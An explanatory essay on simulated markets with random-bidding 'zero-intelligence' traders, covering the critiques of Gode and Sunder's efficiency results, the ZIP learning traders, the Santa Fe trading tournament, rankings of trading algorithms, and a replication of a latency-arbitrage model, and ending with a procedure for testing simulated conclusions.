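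Random prices favour the trades that are worth most. If a constrained buyer with value v and a constrained seller with cost c each name one price, the chance that the bid is at least as high as the ask is

(v − c)² / (2v(200 − c)).

In the market of eight traders, the chance of a trade with the seller whose cost is 30 is 14 per cent for the buyer with value 100 and 2.4 per cent for the buyer with value 50. The first buyer can bid over a wider range, so more of those bids are high enough to trade. The buyer with value 50, who should not trade, therefore tends to lose out to other buyers. For the buyer with value 70 and the seller with cost 65, the chance is about one in 750. That trade takes a great many attempts, which a computer can make in seconds.

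### What the efficiency figures establish

Gode and Sunder compared their 12 programs, six buyers and six sellers, with people who traded with the same values and costs. Average efficiency was 78.3 per cent with unconstrained programs, 98.7 per cent with constrained programs and 97.6 per cent with people.

The auction contributes little to the unconstrained figure, which may seem high for traders who ignore their own values. Given enough time, unconstrained traders in the market of eight would trade all four units, and efficiency would be 70.8 per cent regardless of who traded with whom. Efficiency would be lower in a market with more units that should not trade.

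Avoiding losses does not guarantee efficiency either. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers, whose values are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses money. But each trade produces a gain of only 1, for a total of 5 out of a possible 15.

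The auction prevents most such pairings by giving priority to high bids and low asks. Sunder reports how much this helps in a very simple market, and the calculation is short. One seller has a unit that cost nothing and sells it to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at β, which is less than 1. Everyone bids at random up to their value, so the crowd's highest bid is close to β. The buyer with value 1 beats it with probability 1 − β. Otherwise somebody in the crowd wins, and the surplus is β. Expected efficiency is therefore

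(1 − β) + β².

Efficiency is lowest, at 75 per cent, when β is one half. The crowd rarely wins if it places a low value on the good, and little surplus is lost when the winner values the good almost as much as the best buyer does. Letting sellers name random asks as well raises the minimum to about 80 per cent.

These results show that in double auctions of this kind, traders who avoid losses can realise nearly all the surplus without memory, learning or any attempt to maximise profit. High efficiency in a laboratory market is therefore not evidence that the people in it traded cleverly.

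It doesn't follow that people trade at random, because efficiency depends only on who ends up trading, and two groups can reach the same efficiency in different ways. Gode and Sunder wrote that their programs were "not intended as descriptive models of individual behavior", as Duffy notes.

Random bidding is not an equilibrium strategy, because a single trader could gain by departing from it. A seller with cost 30 who asks at random names a price of 40 or less about 6 per cent of the time. A buyer with value 100 could wait for such an ask, while a buyer who bids at random might bid 95 and have it accepted.

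But Gode and Sunder also made bolder claims, and most of the objections concern these. They wrote that human motivation and ability had an effect of "a second-order magnitude at best", and that the auction's discipline also brought prices to equilibrium.

### Prices that miss the equilibrium

Prices in random markets become less variable within a period. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers tend to trade first and leave, so the remaining traders can agree only on prices in a narrower range. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) repeated the simulation for 1,000 periods in a market with an equilibrium price of 55 to 60. Prices averaged 67 across all trades, with a standard deviation of 23, and 53 across the last trades of each period, with a standard deviation of 12. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the definition,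 since prices were just as widely scattered at the start of every new period. In Smith's markets, by contrast, people brought what they had learned into the next period.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that even the average price can differ from the equilibrium price, by a predictable amount, when supply and demand are not symmetric. Suppose three buyers each value a unit at 100, and five sellers each have a cost of 50. At any price above 50, five sellers want to sell but at most three buyers want to buy, so the equilibrium price is 50. Constrained sellers never ask less than their cost, so every trade is at 50 or more, and the average price is above 50 unless every trade is at exactly 50.

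The size of the error is easy to estimate. If a random bid and a random ask cross, both lie between 50 and 100, and every combination is equally likely. The ask then averages 66.7 and the bid 83.3. Either may have come first, so the price averages 75, halfway between cost and value. Having more sellers than buyers affects who quotes first, which shifts this average somewhat but cannot bring it down to 50. Efficiency is still 100 per cent once all three buyers have traded, because it makes no difference which sellers they buy from.

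People trade closer to the equilibrium price in such markets than random bidders do. When sellers had five units too many in Kimbrough and Smyth's experiment, prices by the fifth period were about 8 cents above the equilibrium of $15.40. Buyers valued units at $17.70, so random bids and asks that crossed would have averaged $16.55, or $1.15 above equilibrium.

Cliff and Bruten's objection refutes any general claim that the rules alone bring prices to equilibrium, but not the claim about efficiency. Random traders are also sensitive to the range of possible prices, which sometimes helps explain laboratory results. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium should have no effect, yet such ceilings lowered prices in laboratory experiments published in 1981. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that ceilings also lower prices when traders bid at random. In the example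 with three buyers, suppose the market rejects all orders above 70. The equilibrium is still 50, but a random bid and ask that cross now lie between 50 and 70, so the average price falls from 75 to 60. The random model accounted for many, but not all, of the laboratory results that the theory could not explain.

### A market whose supply never runs out

If prices in markets with random bidders settle only because the traders with the most to gain leave, then replacing those traders should keep prices from settling. Brewer and colleagues tested this with human traders and with programs.

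Each of 16 Caltech undergraduates had a private window on a computer screen showing offers from the experimenter. A private offer to buy at 140 is the same as an induced value of 140. Once a subject used an offer, or after two minutes, the software passed it to somebody else, so the full set of values and costs stayed in the market however much trading had taken place. The subjects knew only that new offers could appear at any time.

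When traders bid at random in this market, the price of each trade is a new draw from the same distribution, so prices cannot settle. The table shows average prices, with standard deviations in brackets, for four of the sets of values and costs. The equilibrium is the one implied by the offers present at any moment.

| Equilibrium price | People, first 100 trades | People, final 38 to 93 trades | Random traders, all trades |
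|---|---|---|---|
| 55–60 | 81.2 (9.2) | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26.0) |
| 55–60, with some higher buyers' values | 85.1 (7.4) | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (40.7) |
| 80–85 | 114.3 (9.9) | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (40.6) |
| 205–210 | 183.9 (15.7) | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (31.9) |

The spread of people's prices fell by more than half in every case, while random traders' prices stayed widely scattered through more than a million trades. However, people did not settle at the equilibrium in the first column. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to how fast units circulate. A buyer with a value of 200 trades quickly, and that value then passes to another buyer who also trades quickly, so high values turn up more often than low ones. Counting each value and cost as many times as it appeared gives an equilibrium that fits people's final prices much better. That equilibrium is also close to the average price among random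 traders, which the researchers found puzzling.

Only three groups of students took part, so the exact levels at which prices settled are weak evidence, but the difference in scatter is too large to be an accident. It shows that people have some way of reaching a common price that does not depend on the best traders leaving the market, though the experiment doesn't show what it is. Brewer and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked a different question from Gode and Sunder, who were mainly interested in efficiency.

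### Costs that depend on taking part

Random traders can also produce inefficient outcomes. Duffy describes an experiment by Van Boening and Wilcox in which sellers had no cost per unit but a large avoidable cost, which a seller pays only after deciding to trade. A bakery that must heat its oven before selling any bread has a cost of this kind.

Suppose three buyers each value a unit at 40. Two sellers can each supply three units, and each pays a fixed cost of 60 if they sell anything. If one seller serves all three buyers, the surplus is 120 − 60 = 60. If the second seller makes even one of the sales, both pay the 60 and the surplus is zero. Efficiency now depends on one seller staying out, and a high bid or a low ask does little to make that happen.

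The no-loss rule also becomes hard to apply. A seller who expects to sell three units can break even at 20 each, but loses 35 if they ask 25 and sell only one. Whoever programs a random seller has to decide how many sales the seller expects, a judgement the original algorithm did not need.

People also found these markets difficult, and efficiency was much lower than in an ordinary double auction. Random traders did significantly worse than people. The 1993 result therefore holds for markets in which each unit has its own known value or cost and a trader can tell from a single price whether a trade will lose money.

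### Whose rule is the no-loss rule?

The constrained programs realised 20 percentage points more of the surplus than the unconstrained ones. Gode and Sunder credited the difference to the market, describing the constraint as a budget limit that the auction enforces. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the constraint is a restriction on the traders' behaviour.

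An exchange has good reason to stop buyers from bidding more money than they have. If a buyer has 150, the exchange can reject a bid of 160. But if the good is worth 100 to that buyer, the exchange has no reason to reject a bid of 120, and could not do so anyway because it doesn't know the buyer's value. A ban on bidding above value is equivalent to a budget limit only if every buyer has exactly as much money as the good is worth to them. Even then, the two differ when buyers want several units. A buyer who values two units at 100 and 80 could need 180 in all, and a budget of 180 would not stop a bid of 150 for the first.

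Economists call people individually rational if they accept only trades that leave them no worse off. By this reading, the experiment compared traders who have that much rationality with traders who have none, and found that the difference matters a great deal.

Sunder later conceded part of the point. He described the result as showing that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough, and called the no-loss condition so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the limits that markets impose. This is a fair defence in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the values and some experimenters block trades at a loss, but Gjerstad and Shachat are right about real exchanges. As Duffy points out, people do not always meet the condition either. Laboratory subjects sometimes bid more than values they know perfectly well.

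Traders must also sell their cheapest unit first. Duffy notes that this requirement is not a rule of the double auction and seems important to the results, and Tubaro counts it as a second assumption about behaviour. It is a rule of the experiment when the laboratory imposes it, as Sunder's software did, but traders in the field would have to choose to follow it.

Gjerstad and Shachat go too far in the other direction when they conclude that individual rationality is sufficient for an efficient outcome. They rely on a 1975 theorem by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter that random proposals will eventually exhaust all gains from trade if nobody accepts a loss. That process lets people trade again, but Gode and Sunder's traders cannot resell. If the buyer with value 50 gets a unit that the buyer with value 70 should have had, the first buyer keeps it. In Tubaro's example, efficiency is only 33 per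 cent even though nobody makes a loss. The near-perfect efficiency reported in 1993 needed both the no-loss rule and an auction that favours high bids and low asks.

The same paper reports that, in a standard market, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for people who had already had five periods of practice. It was 1.74 for a third kind of trader, which uses recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted and then names the price with the highest expected profit. Matching human prices therefore seems to require some learning, but nothing as demanding as working out an equilibrium strategy.

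### A random trader that learns a margin

Cliff and Bruten also proposed a remedy they called zero-intelligence plus (ZIP). A ZIP trader aims for a profit margin and adjusts it after seeing what happens to other traders' orders. Cliff (2006) gives the details in *ZIP60*.

A seller with cost c and margin μ names the price p = c(1 + μ). With a cost of 50 and a margin of 40 per cent, the price is 70. After each order in the market, at some price q, sellers respond as follows:

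- If somebody accepted the order, every seller whose own price is q or less raises their margin, because they could have charged more.
- If the accepted order was a bid, sellers who still have units and whose price is q or more lower their margins, because they would have missed the sale.
- If the order was an ask and nobody accepted it, sellers who still have units and whose price is q or more lower their margins, because even a cheaper ask failed.

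Buyers follow the mirror image of these rules. They bid v(1 − μ), so a higher margin means a lower bid.

The rules give only the direction of the change. For its size, the trader sets a target price τ a little beyond q, using small random adjustments, and moves part of the way there:

Δ = β(τ − p),

where β is the learning rate. The trader then blends this step with the previous one, so that a single odd order does not cause a lurch:

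Γ = γ × (previous Γ) + (1 − γ)Δ.

The new margin is (p + Γ)/c − 1. Suppose the seller asking 70 sees a rival's ask of 60 fail, so the target might be 59. With a learning rate of 0.3 and no blending, the step is 0.3 × (59 − 70) = −3.3, so the seller's price falls to 66.7 and the margin to 33.4 per cent. If γ were 0.5 and there were no earlier change to blend in, the price would fall by half as much.

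ZIP handles the case of the five sellers who all have costs of 50. Two of them will fail to sell, and each failed ask makes them lower their prices, which pushes the market price towards 50. Random sellers don't lower their prices after a failed ask. Cliff and Bruten reported that groups of ZIP traders came significantly closer to human results than random traders did. Duffy agreed that the comparison with Smith's data was encouraging, but noted in 2006 that nobody had checked in detail whether people adjust their margins as the program does.

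ZIP traders learn their margins inside the model, but their learning rules come from the designer. Cliff describes these as rules of thumb that he reached by introspection and trial and error. He also first set the algorithm's eight parameters, such as those for the range of learning rates, by educated guesses. In later versions, a genetic algorithm set these values by repeatedly keeping the best candidates and varying them. It scored each candidate by how close prices stayed to equilibrium. Because the search selected traders for convergence, their convergence is weak evidence about why prices converge among people.

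Cliff's experiments suggest that testing market rules with such traders can mislead. In an ordinary double auction, the next order is equally likely to come from a buyer or a seller. Cliff let the genetic algorithm vary that probability along with the traders' eight numbers, and it often settled on lopsided auctions that seemed to work better than the ordinary kind. When Cliff repeated the search with a more elaborate trader that had 60 numbers to set, lopsided auctions appeared much less often. Cliff concluded that the earlier gains were probably a product of the simpler traders, though the new results did not settle the matter. A designer who relied only on the first search might have recommended changing the auction to suit a weakness in the programs.

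### A baseline for the effect of rules

Random traders have been most useful as a baseline. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand falls as price rises even if consumers choose at random, because their budgets limit what they can buy. Somebody with $100 who picks a random quantity they can afford buys 50 units on average at a price of $1 and 25 at $2. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the same approach to markets, in which researchers simulate traders with no strategy to find the effect of the market mechanism, then attribute whatever the simulation does not reproduce to the traders' behaviour.

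Suppose one buyer values a good at 1, one seller has a cost of 0, and each names a random price between 0 and 1. The buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask half the time, so an auction that allows only one attempt loses half the surplus on average. If they can keep trying, they will eventually trade. Repeated quoting therefore makes up for a lack of skill in this market, and skill should matter more when people have only one chance.

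Comparing people with random traders can also show what people learn. Duffy describes an experiment by Sadrieh with a double auction in which buyers and sellers took turns. Traders often made offers that were worse for themselves than the equilibrium price. Inexperienced people did this about as often as random traders, but people learned to avoid it with experience. The random traders were a poorer guide to prices. In the simulations, prices approached equilibrium from above or below depending on which side stood to gain more, while among people they usually rose from below in either case.

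Using the baseline does not require believing that people bid at random, and it has few settings for a designer to adjust. The designer still chooses the upper limit of 200, the equal probability of every price and the number of attempts, and a careful study varies all three.

A seller cannot use a random-bidding baseline to choose between auction rules if traders would change their bids in response to the rules. Suppose two buyers with values of up to 100 each bid at random between zero and their value. A first-price rule then raises 37 on average and a second-price rule only 13, although the two rules raise the same average revenue when bidders play the equilibrium under each.

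## Testing whether a simulated result depends on the strategies supplied

A comparison of auction rules can mislead even when the simulated traders are programmed to bid sensibly instead of at random. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and a programmer makes both bid their full value. First-price revenue then averages 2/3 and second-price revenue 1/3, so the first-price rule appears to raise twice as much. In equilibrium, first-price bidders bid half their value, and both rules raise 1/3 on average.

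An obvious robustness check does not reveal this mistake. A programmer who suspects that truthful bidding is too simple might rerun the comparison with bidders who bid 90, 70 or 50 per cent of their values. If they bid a fraction k of their values, the first-price rule raises 2k/3 and the second-price rule raises k/3, so the first-price rule raises twice as much whatever k is. The result looks robust because the programmer changed the bidding by the same amount under both rules, when bidders would bid below their values only under the first-price rule.

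Checking whether a single bidder could gain by changing strategy exposes the problem. Against a truthful rival in a first-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 earns nothing by bidding 0.8. Bidding 0.4 instead wins 40 per cent of the time and earns 0.4 per win, or 0.16 on average. In the second-price auction, no change from truthful bidding would help. Truthful bidding is therefore a good guess about behaviour in the second-price auction but a poor one in the first-price auction.

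Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised forecasting models that took people's spending and investing habits from past data and kept them fixed while simulating a new government policy. He argued that people had adopted those habits under the old policy and would change them under the new one. For auctions, the critique implies that fixed strategies are most misleading when a study compares rules that would lead traders to change their strategies.

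Fixed strategies are less of a problem when the conclusion does not depend on how much traders shade their bids. In the example, the bidder with the higher value wins whether both bid their full value or half of it, so a researcher could correctly conclude that both rules are efficient. Fixed strategies may also describe the short run well, because many trading programs will still have their old settings the day after an exchange changes its rules.

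### Thirty programs and a prize

A researcher can reduce the influence of one designer's assumptions by asking other people for strategies. For its 1990 tournament, the Santa Fe Institute invited entries from business students, computer scientists, game theorists and experienced traders from the New York and Chicago exchanges. It divided $10,000 in prize money in proportion to each program's trading profits, which gave entrants a reason to aim for profit rather than to illustrate a theory.

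Trading alternated between two steps. In the first, every trader could name a price, and the highest bid and lowest ask became the standing bid and ask. In the second, only the trader who held the standing bid could accept the standing ask, and only the trader who held the standing ask could accept the standing bid. If neither accepted, everyone could name a better price. In its instructions, the institute mentioned a tactic of holding back until a trade seemed imminent and then jumping in, but warned that this would require good knowledge of how the other traders were likely to behave.

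In *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) compared 30 programs from the tournament. A simple rule of thumb written by the economist Todd Kaplan significantly outperformed programs that predicted prices statistically, optimised explicitly or used sophisticated learning methods. Kaplan's rule was a version of the waiting tactic and needed very little knowledge of the other traders.

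A buyer using Kaplan's rule stays silent while the other traders bid, until the standing ask is lower than the previous period's prices, the standing bid and ask have almost met, or time is running out. Suppose the market of eight has a standing bid of 68 and a standing ask of 70, and the buyer with value 90 uses Kaplan's rule. The buyer bids 70, which makes it the holder of the standing bid, and then accepts the ask for a gain of 20. The other traders did all the bargaining that brought the ask down to 70, while the Kaplan buyer revealed nothing about its value.

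Waiting is profitable only if somebody else names prices. Posada and López-Paredes call traders who wait parasitic, and note that no trade takes place if every trader is parasitic. The instruction to act before time runs out makes this failure less severe, but if all eight traders wait until the last moment, they must name prices with no earlier bids or asks to guide them.

The mix of traders can change which strategy wins. Suppose traders meet in pairs with 20 to divide. Two active traders get 10 each. When an active trader meets one who waits, the active trader gets 6 and the waiting trader gets 14. Two waiting traders get nothing. If a share w of the other traders wait, a waiting trader expects to earn 14(1 − w) and an active one 10 − 4w.

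| Share of traders who wait | Average gain from waiting | Average gain from being active | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | 9.6 | 1% |
| 40% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 16% |
| 70% | 4.2 | 7.2 | 49% |

Waiting would be the best strategy in a tournament where one program in ten waits and the worst where seven in ten do. Kaplan's victory showed that the waiting rule did well against the programs people happened to enter, but not that a market should consist of such traders or that a sensible simulation could use the winning program for everyone.

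The tournament's findings about the market as a whole are more general. Miller, Palmer and Rust report that prices among the varied programs typically converged to the competitive equilibrium and that the goods went almost entirely to the traders who valued them most. Since many people had written the programs independently, no single designer's habits can explain this. Human traders and constrained random bidders also reach high efficiency, so the efficiency result is well supported for ordinary markets. But Posada and López-Paredes varied the proportions of Kaplan traders and two adaptive kinds on both sides of the market, and found that both efficiency and convergence depended on the proportions, with prices sometimes failing to converge.

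### How far outside entries help

Soliciting strategies from outsiders is a good way to offset one designer's blind spots, but the entrants can share some of them. The Santa Fe Institute gave entrants a working sample program to modify, which saved them a great deal of work but may also have made their entries more alike. People who enter programming contests are also not a random sample of traders.

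Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich used a more demanding version of the idea in a different setting, a game in which two firms with different costs chose how much to produce in each of 20 periods. Experienced players wrote programs for the game over three rounds. Their final programs typically used ideas of fairness to pick a target for cooperation, then rewarded moves towards it and punished moves away. An economist writing both programs would probably have made each firm predict its rival's output and choose the most profitable response, but the players' programs typically did neither. The closer a program was to the typical pattern, the better it tended to do.

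The result suggests that outsiders can supply behaviour that a theorist would have left out. Repeated rounds also let people correct programs that had failed for silly reasons. But the behaviour arose in a game in which two firms meet 20 times and can punish each other, so it does not justify programming fairness into a market with many traders.

Solicited strategies are also fixed once the contest ends. The Santa Fe programs suited a market in which only the holder of the standing bid could accept an ask. If a researcher reran them under a rule that let anyone accept, the entrants would have no chance to revise them, and the comparison would have the same flaw as the one between truthful bidders. To compare two rules properly, a tournament should invite separate entries for each rule or let entrants revise their programs after the rule changes.

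### The ranking of trading programs

Researchers who simulate a market often fill it with the best strategy in the published literature, so they depend on other people's rankings. For years the accepted order was Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) first, then GDX, then zero-intelligence plus (ZIP), with constrained random bidders last. Snashall and Cliff remark that a reader of the literature might have thought the design of trading programs was a solved problem.

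The tests behind the ranking usually took one of two forms. In the first, half the buyers and half the sellers used one program and the rest used the other, with matching values so that neither program had an advantage. In the second, a single trader switched to the new program while all the others kept the old one. Both tests are sensible, but they cover only a few of the possible mixes. A 2015 master's thesis by Daniel Vach tried more mixes of AA, GDX and ZIP. *Fools Rush In* (2019) reports that AA led only when a significant share of the other traders also used it, and that otherwise GDX and ZIP regularly beat it.

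In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff followed this up with the 3.4 million sessions mentioned earlier, which covered a wide range of mixes of a slightly modified AA, ZIP, random bidders and a program called Shaver. Shaver does not learn or predict anything; it improves on the best price on its own side by the smallest permitted amount, unless that would mean trading at a loss.

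In the standard test, all traders receive new units to trade at the same moment, and the equilibrium price stays fixed. Cliff also ran a version in which new units arrived continuously and the equilibrium price followed a record of real market prices. According to *Time Matters* (2021), Shaver and ZIP earned significantly more than AA under these conditions. AA may have done worse because it estimates where prices are settling, which is harder when they never settle, but the experiments do not establish this.

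The ranking also depends on whether the simulator accounts for response time. The simulator in most of these studies runs programs one at a time and ignores how long each takes to respond. In the parallel simulator of *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, every program gets an equal share of the computer's time, and a fast program may send a second order before a slow one has computed its first.

*Methods Matter* combined both changes. It ran each pair of programs in both simulators, once with a steady equilibrium price and once with one that rose and fell in a wave. Besides Shaver, it included Giveaway, which bids its value or asks its cost. The table shows, for six of the 15 pairs, the percentage of sessions in which traders using the first program earned more on average than those using the second.

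| Pair | Steady price, one at a time | Steady price, parallel | Moving price, one at a time | Moving price, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA against GDX | 60 | 51 | 81 | 46 |
| AA against ZIP | 71 | 65 | 80 | 49 |
| GDX against ZIP | 83 | 45 | 68 | 26 |
| GDX against random bidders | 72 | 56 | 58 | 46 |
| Shaver against GDX | 60 | 21 | 80 | 14 |
| Giveaway against GDX | 35 | 59 | 58 | 71 |

The first column roughly reproduces the old ranking, so the earlier researchers had reported their results correctly. When prices moved, switching to the parallel simulator changed the winner in seven of the 15 pairs, and no program then beat all the others.

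Neither change alone removed AA from the top. With a steady price in the parallel simulator, it clearly beat four programs and tied with GDX, and with a moving price in the older simulator, it beat all five. It lost to GDX and ZIP only with both changes together. Researchers who varied one assumption at a time, resetting each before trying the next, would have concluded that AA's lead was secure.

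This also makes Cliff's earlier result harder to interpret. AA lost to simpler programs in his tests on the older simulator, but in *Methods Matter* it won on that simulator even with moving prices. Prices moved differently in the two studies, and *Methods Matter* tested programs in pairs instead of mixing four kinds. Moving prices alone therefore don't reliably explain AA's defeat.

Speed also explains only part of the parallel results. GDX, an elaborate program, did worse against ZIP and random bidders when its calculations took time, but it did much better against Shaver, even though Shaver needs almost no time. The parallel results also depend on how fast these particular versions run in Python, so a bank that rewrote GDX for faster hardware might get a different ranking.

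Giveaway's success depends on how the market sets prices. In the market of eight, suppose the buyer with value 100 uses Giveaway and bids 100 when the standing ask is 75. The trade takes place at the earlier order's price, so the buyer pays 75 and gains 25. If no ask is low enough, the bid of 100 stands, and the buyer gains nothing when a seller accepts it. Giveaway profits because its order often arrives second. It would never earn anything in a market where buyers pay what they bid, which is one of the price rules that Ikica and co-authors used with human traders. Comparing the two rules using Giveaway traders would therefore greatly overestimate how much paying their own bids hurts buyers.

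The totals also hide differences between mixes. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, GDX tended to beat random bidders when GDX traders were in the minority and lose to them when they were in the majority. In the parallel simulator, AA could still beat ZIP when few traders used AA, but not when more than half did. Vach had found that AA did well only when other traders used it too. The opponents and the software differed between these studies, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting which way the mix would change the result.

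### Rebuilding a model of split exchanges

Rankings compare the profits of individual traders, but a regulator cares more about whether a rule is good for the market. In the United States, shares trade on many exchanges at once, 17 as of 2025. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has said that existing market simulations are not mature enough to guide its policies. *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, a model that Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman published in 2016, addressed this kind of question about market rules, and several policy papers have cited it.

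In the model, investors trade one asset on one exchange or two. Each investor arrives at random times, cancels any old order, chooses at random whether to buy or sell, and names a price that would give them a randomly chosen gain. With two exchanges, an investor sees prices at their home exchange immediately, but sees the best price across both exchanges only after a delay. Some versions add an arbitrageur, a trader who sees both exchanges with no delay. If one investor bids 100 on one exchange while another asks 90 on the other, the arbitrageur buys at 90 and sells at 100.

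Splitting a market can in principle raise surplus. In the market of eight, efficiency fell when the buyer who valued the good at 50 traded early with the seller whose cost was 30. If those two are on different exchanges, they may not meet before better partners arrive. Wah and Wellman found that a split sometimes helped in this way, but that the arbitrageur cancelled the benefit.

In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, published in April 2026, Ethan Ratliff-Crain and three co-authors tried to rebuild the model from its published description. They judged their success on a scale that Robert Axtell and co-authors proposed in 1996:

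- **Numerical identity.** Both models produce exactly the same numbers. If the model involves chance, this normally requires the same code and the same random seeds.
- **Distributional equivalence.** Individual runs differ, but no statistical test can tell the two sets of results apart.
- **Relational equivalence.** The models agree on the direction of each effect, such as whether surplus falls when an arbitrageur enters, but not necessarily on its size.

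Wah and Wellman published average surpluses but not how much they varied between runs, and showed their other results only in graphs. The replicators therefore could not fully test distributional equivalence, but they could check whether the averages matched, which is a stricter test than relational equivalence.

The replicators first tried a standard statistical test, and checked it by comparing their own model with itself. When both sets of runs come from identical code, a test at the 5 per cent level should reject a match about 5 per cent of the time, but this one did so between 17 and 49 per cent of the time. Part of the reason is that the test treated the target average as exact, although it also came from random runs. If each of two averages has a standard error of s, the gap between them has a standard error of √2 × s, and a test that allows only for s rejects a true match about 17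 per cent of the time. The replicators therefore ran 500,000 simulations per setting, ten times as many as the original, and compared the published average with the spread of averages in samples of the original size. The false rejection rate fell to between 5 and 8 per cent.

The published description also did not give the asset's starting value, explain how to round prices and arrival times to whole numbers, or say how to measure the gap between bid and ask when one side of the market was empty. The replicators had to make these choices themselves. Most of the choices look harmless, and the rebuilt model matched the published averages for markets with a single exchange. It did not match them for split markets, and the mismatch was larger when prices reached investors with a delay.

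### Two readings of the greedy rule

The largest difference came from an instruction that the original paper described in two sentences. If the current price would already give an investor a set fraction of the gain they were asking for, the investor takes that price instead of posting an order and waiting. The replicators called this the greedy strategy, after a label in the code.

Suppose a buyer values the asset at 100 and plans to bid 80, asking for a gain of 20. With the fraction set at 0.4, the buyer will settle for a gain of 8 or more. An ask of 90 at the home exchange offers 10, so the buyer should take it. The replicators considered two ways of programming this:

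- **Match the price.** The buyer looks at the home exchange and the delayed information about both exchanges, and bids exactly the lowest ask they can see.
- **Bid full value.** The buyer looks only at the home exchange and, if the ask there is good enough, bids 100 to make sure of getting it.

The first was the replicators' interpretation of the paper. They found the second in software that Wah and Wellman's research group had released in connection with a later study.

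With one exchange, the two versions produce the same trade, because a buyer who bids 100 still pays the standing ask of 90. With two exchanges, they can differ. Suppose the delayed information shows an ask of 85 on the second exchange, but someone has already taken it. The market's routing rule still sends the buyer's order there. If the buyer has bid 100, the arbitrageur can buy at 90 on the first exchange and sell to the buyer at 100 on the second, taking the buyer's gain of 10. If the buyer has bid 85 to match the displayed ask, the arbitrageur can't profit, because the bid is below the ask of 90 on the first exchange.

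The table shows investors' average total surplus in the smallest of the three simulated environments, which had 24 investors. When there is a delay, it is 100 time steps.

| Market | Original paper | Match the price | Bid full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 10,383 | 10,425 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges, no delay | 11,807 | 11,647 | 11,849 |
| Two exchanges, delay | 10,373 | 12,353 | 10,165 |
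| Two exchanges, delay, arbitrageur | 5,919 | 11,087 | 4,886 |

In the original results, splitting the market and adding an arbitrageur reduced investors' surplus by 43 per cent. When investors used the match-the-price rule, the same change raised their surplus by 6 per cent. The study had 13 combinations with an arbitrageur across the three environments. Investors did better than on a single exchange in one of the 13 according to the original paper, and in 12 when they matched the price. With the match-the-price rule, splitting the market also sped up trading in every setting, whereas the original paper had reported no general improvement.

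Wah and Wellman's own program probably had investors bid something close to full value. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues put that rule into their model, its surpluses came much closer to the published ones and it reproduced most of the reported relationships, although the averages still did not match whenever there was a delay. But Wah and Wellman write that setting the fraction to 1 is the same as having no greedy rule. That is true when investors match the price but not when they bid full value, because a bid of 100 can still end up on the wrong exchange. A reader who relied only on the text would therefore have had good reason to build a model that gives the opposite answer about investors' welfare.

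Running the released software did not settle the question. It matched seven of eight results in the later study, but produced about 10 per cent too much surplus here, even with a single exchange. It also treated every order as a buy order when choosing which exchange to send it to, which looked like a mistake. Doing the same in the rebuilt model generally made the match worse.

The reversal may also depend on the strategies supplied. Wah and Wellman searched 11 strategies for mixes close to equilibrium, so that investors could respond to each market design. The replicators reused those mixes without searching again. If investors who match the price do best with different shading, the mixes are no longer equilibria in the rebuilt model, and its comparison of one exchange with two has the flaw that Lucas described. The replication shows that the original conclusion depends on the greedy rule,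 but it does not establish that splitting a market benefits investors.

One conclusion that survived was that adding the arbitrageur to a split market lowered investors' surplus. This happened in all 13 combinations, both in the original results and with both versions of the greedy rule, though in one case the difference was negligible. The harm was usually much smaller when investors matched the price. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the arbitrageur's effect within this family of models, but not about its size or about the effect of splitting the market. In an earlier replication, however, Matthew Duffin and John Cartlidge rebuilt a simpler 2013 version of the model and found that arbitrage could benefit split markets when investors used ZIP instead of bidding at random.

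### A procedure for testing a simulated conclusion

These cases suggest a series of checks that a researcher can carry out before relying on a simulation.

1. **State the conclusion as a comparison before running anything.** "Investors gain more surplus on two exchanges than on one" can turn out true or false in each setting. "Fragmentation matters" cannot.

2. **Vary the bidding separately under each rule.** In the opening example, let bidders bid a fraction a of their value under the first-price rule and s under the second-price rule. Average revenues are 2a/3 and s/3, so the first-price rule raises more only if a is greater than s/2. Equilibrium bidding, with a = 1/2 and s = 1, lies exactly on that boundary. A programmer who kept a equal to s would never have come near it.

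3. **Vary the mix of strategies.** Suppose one first-price bidder bids their full value and the other bids half. The bidder with the lower value now wins a quarter of the time, and efficiency falls from 100 to 93.75 per cent. The finding that the first-price rule is fully efficient holds only if both bidders shade alike. The mixes should include a lone newcomer as well as equal shares, and a strategy such as Kaplan's that lives off the others.

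4. **Vary the parameters and the timing, and do so together.** Parameters include the number of traders, their values, how often new units arrive and whether the equilibrium price moves. Timing includes both the delay before traders see prices and the time they take to respond. AA's lead survived moving prices and parallel timing separately but not in combination.

5. **Have somebody else write the program again from the description alone.** Where the two programs disagree, the description is probably incomplete or one of the programs has a mistake. It is worth comparing each program with itself first, to learn how often the statistical test raises a false alarm.

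6. **Report where the conclusion holds and where it fails.** "Investors gained in 12 of 13 settings with one greedy rule and in one of 13 with the other" is more useful than an average over all 26, which would suggest that splitting the market makes little difference.

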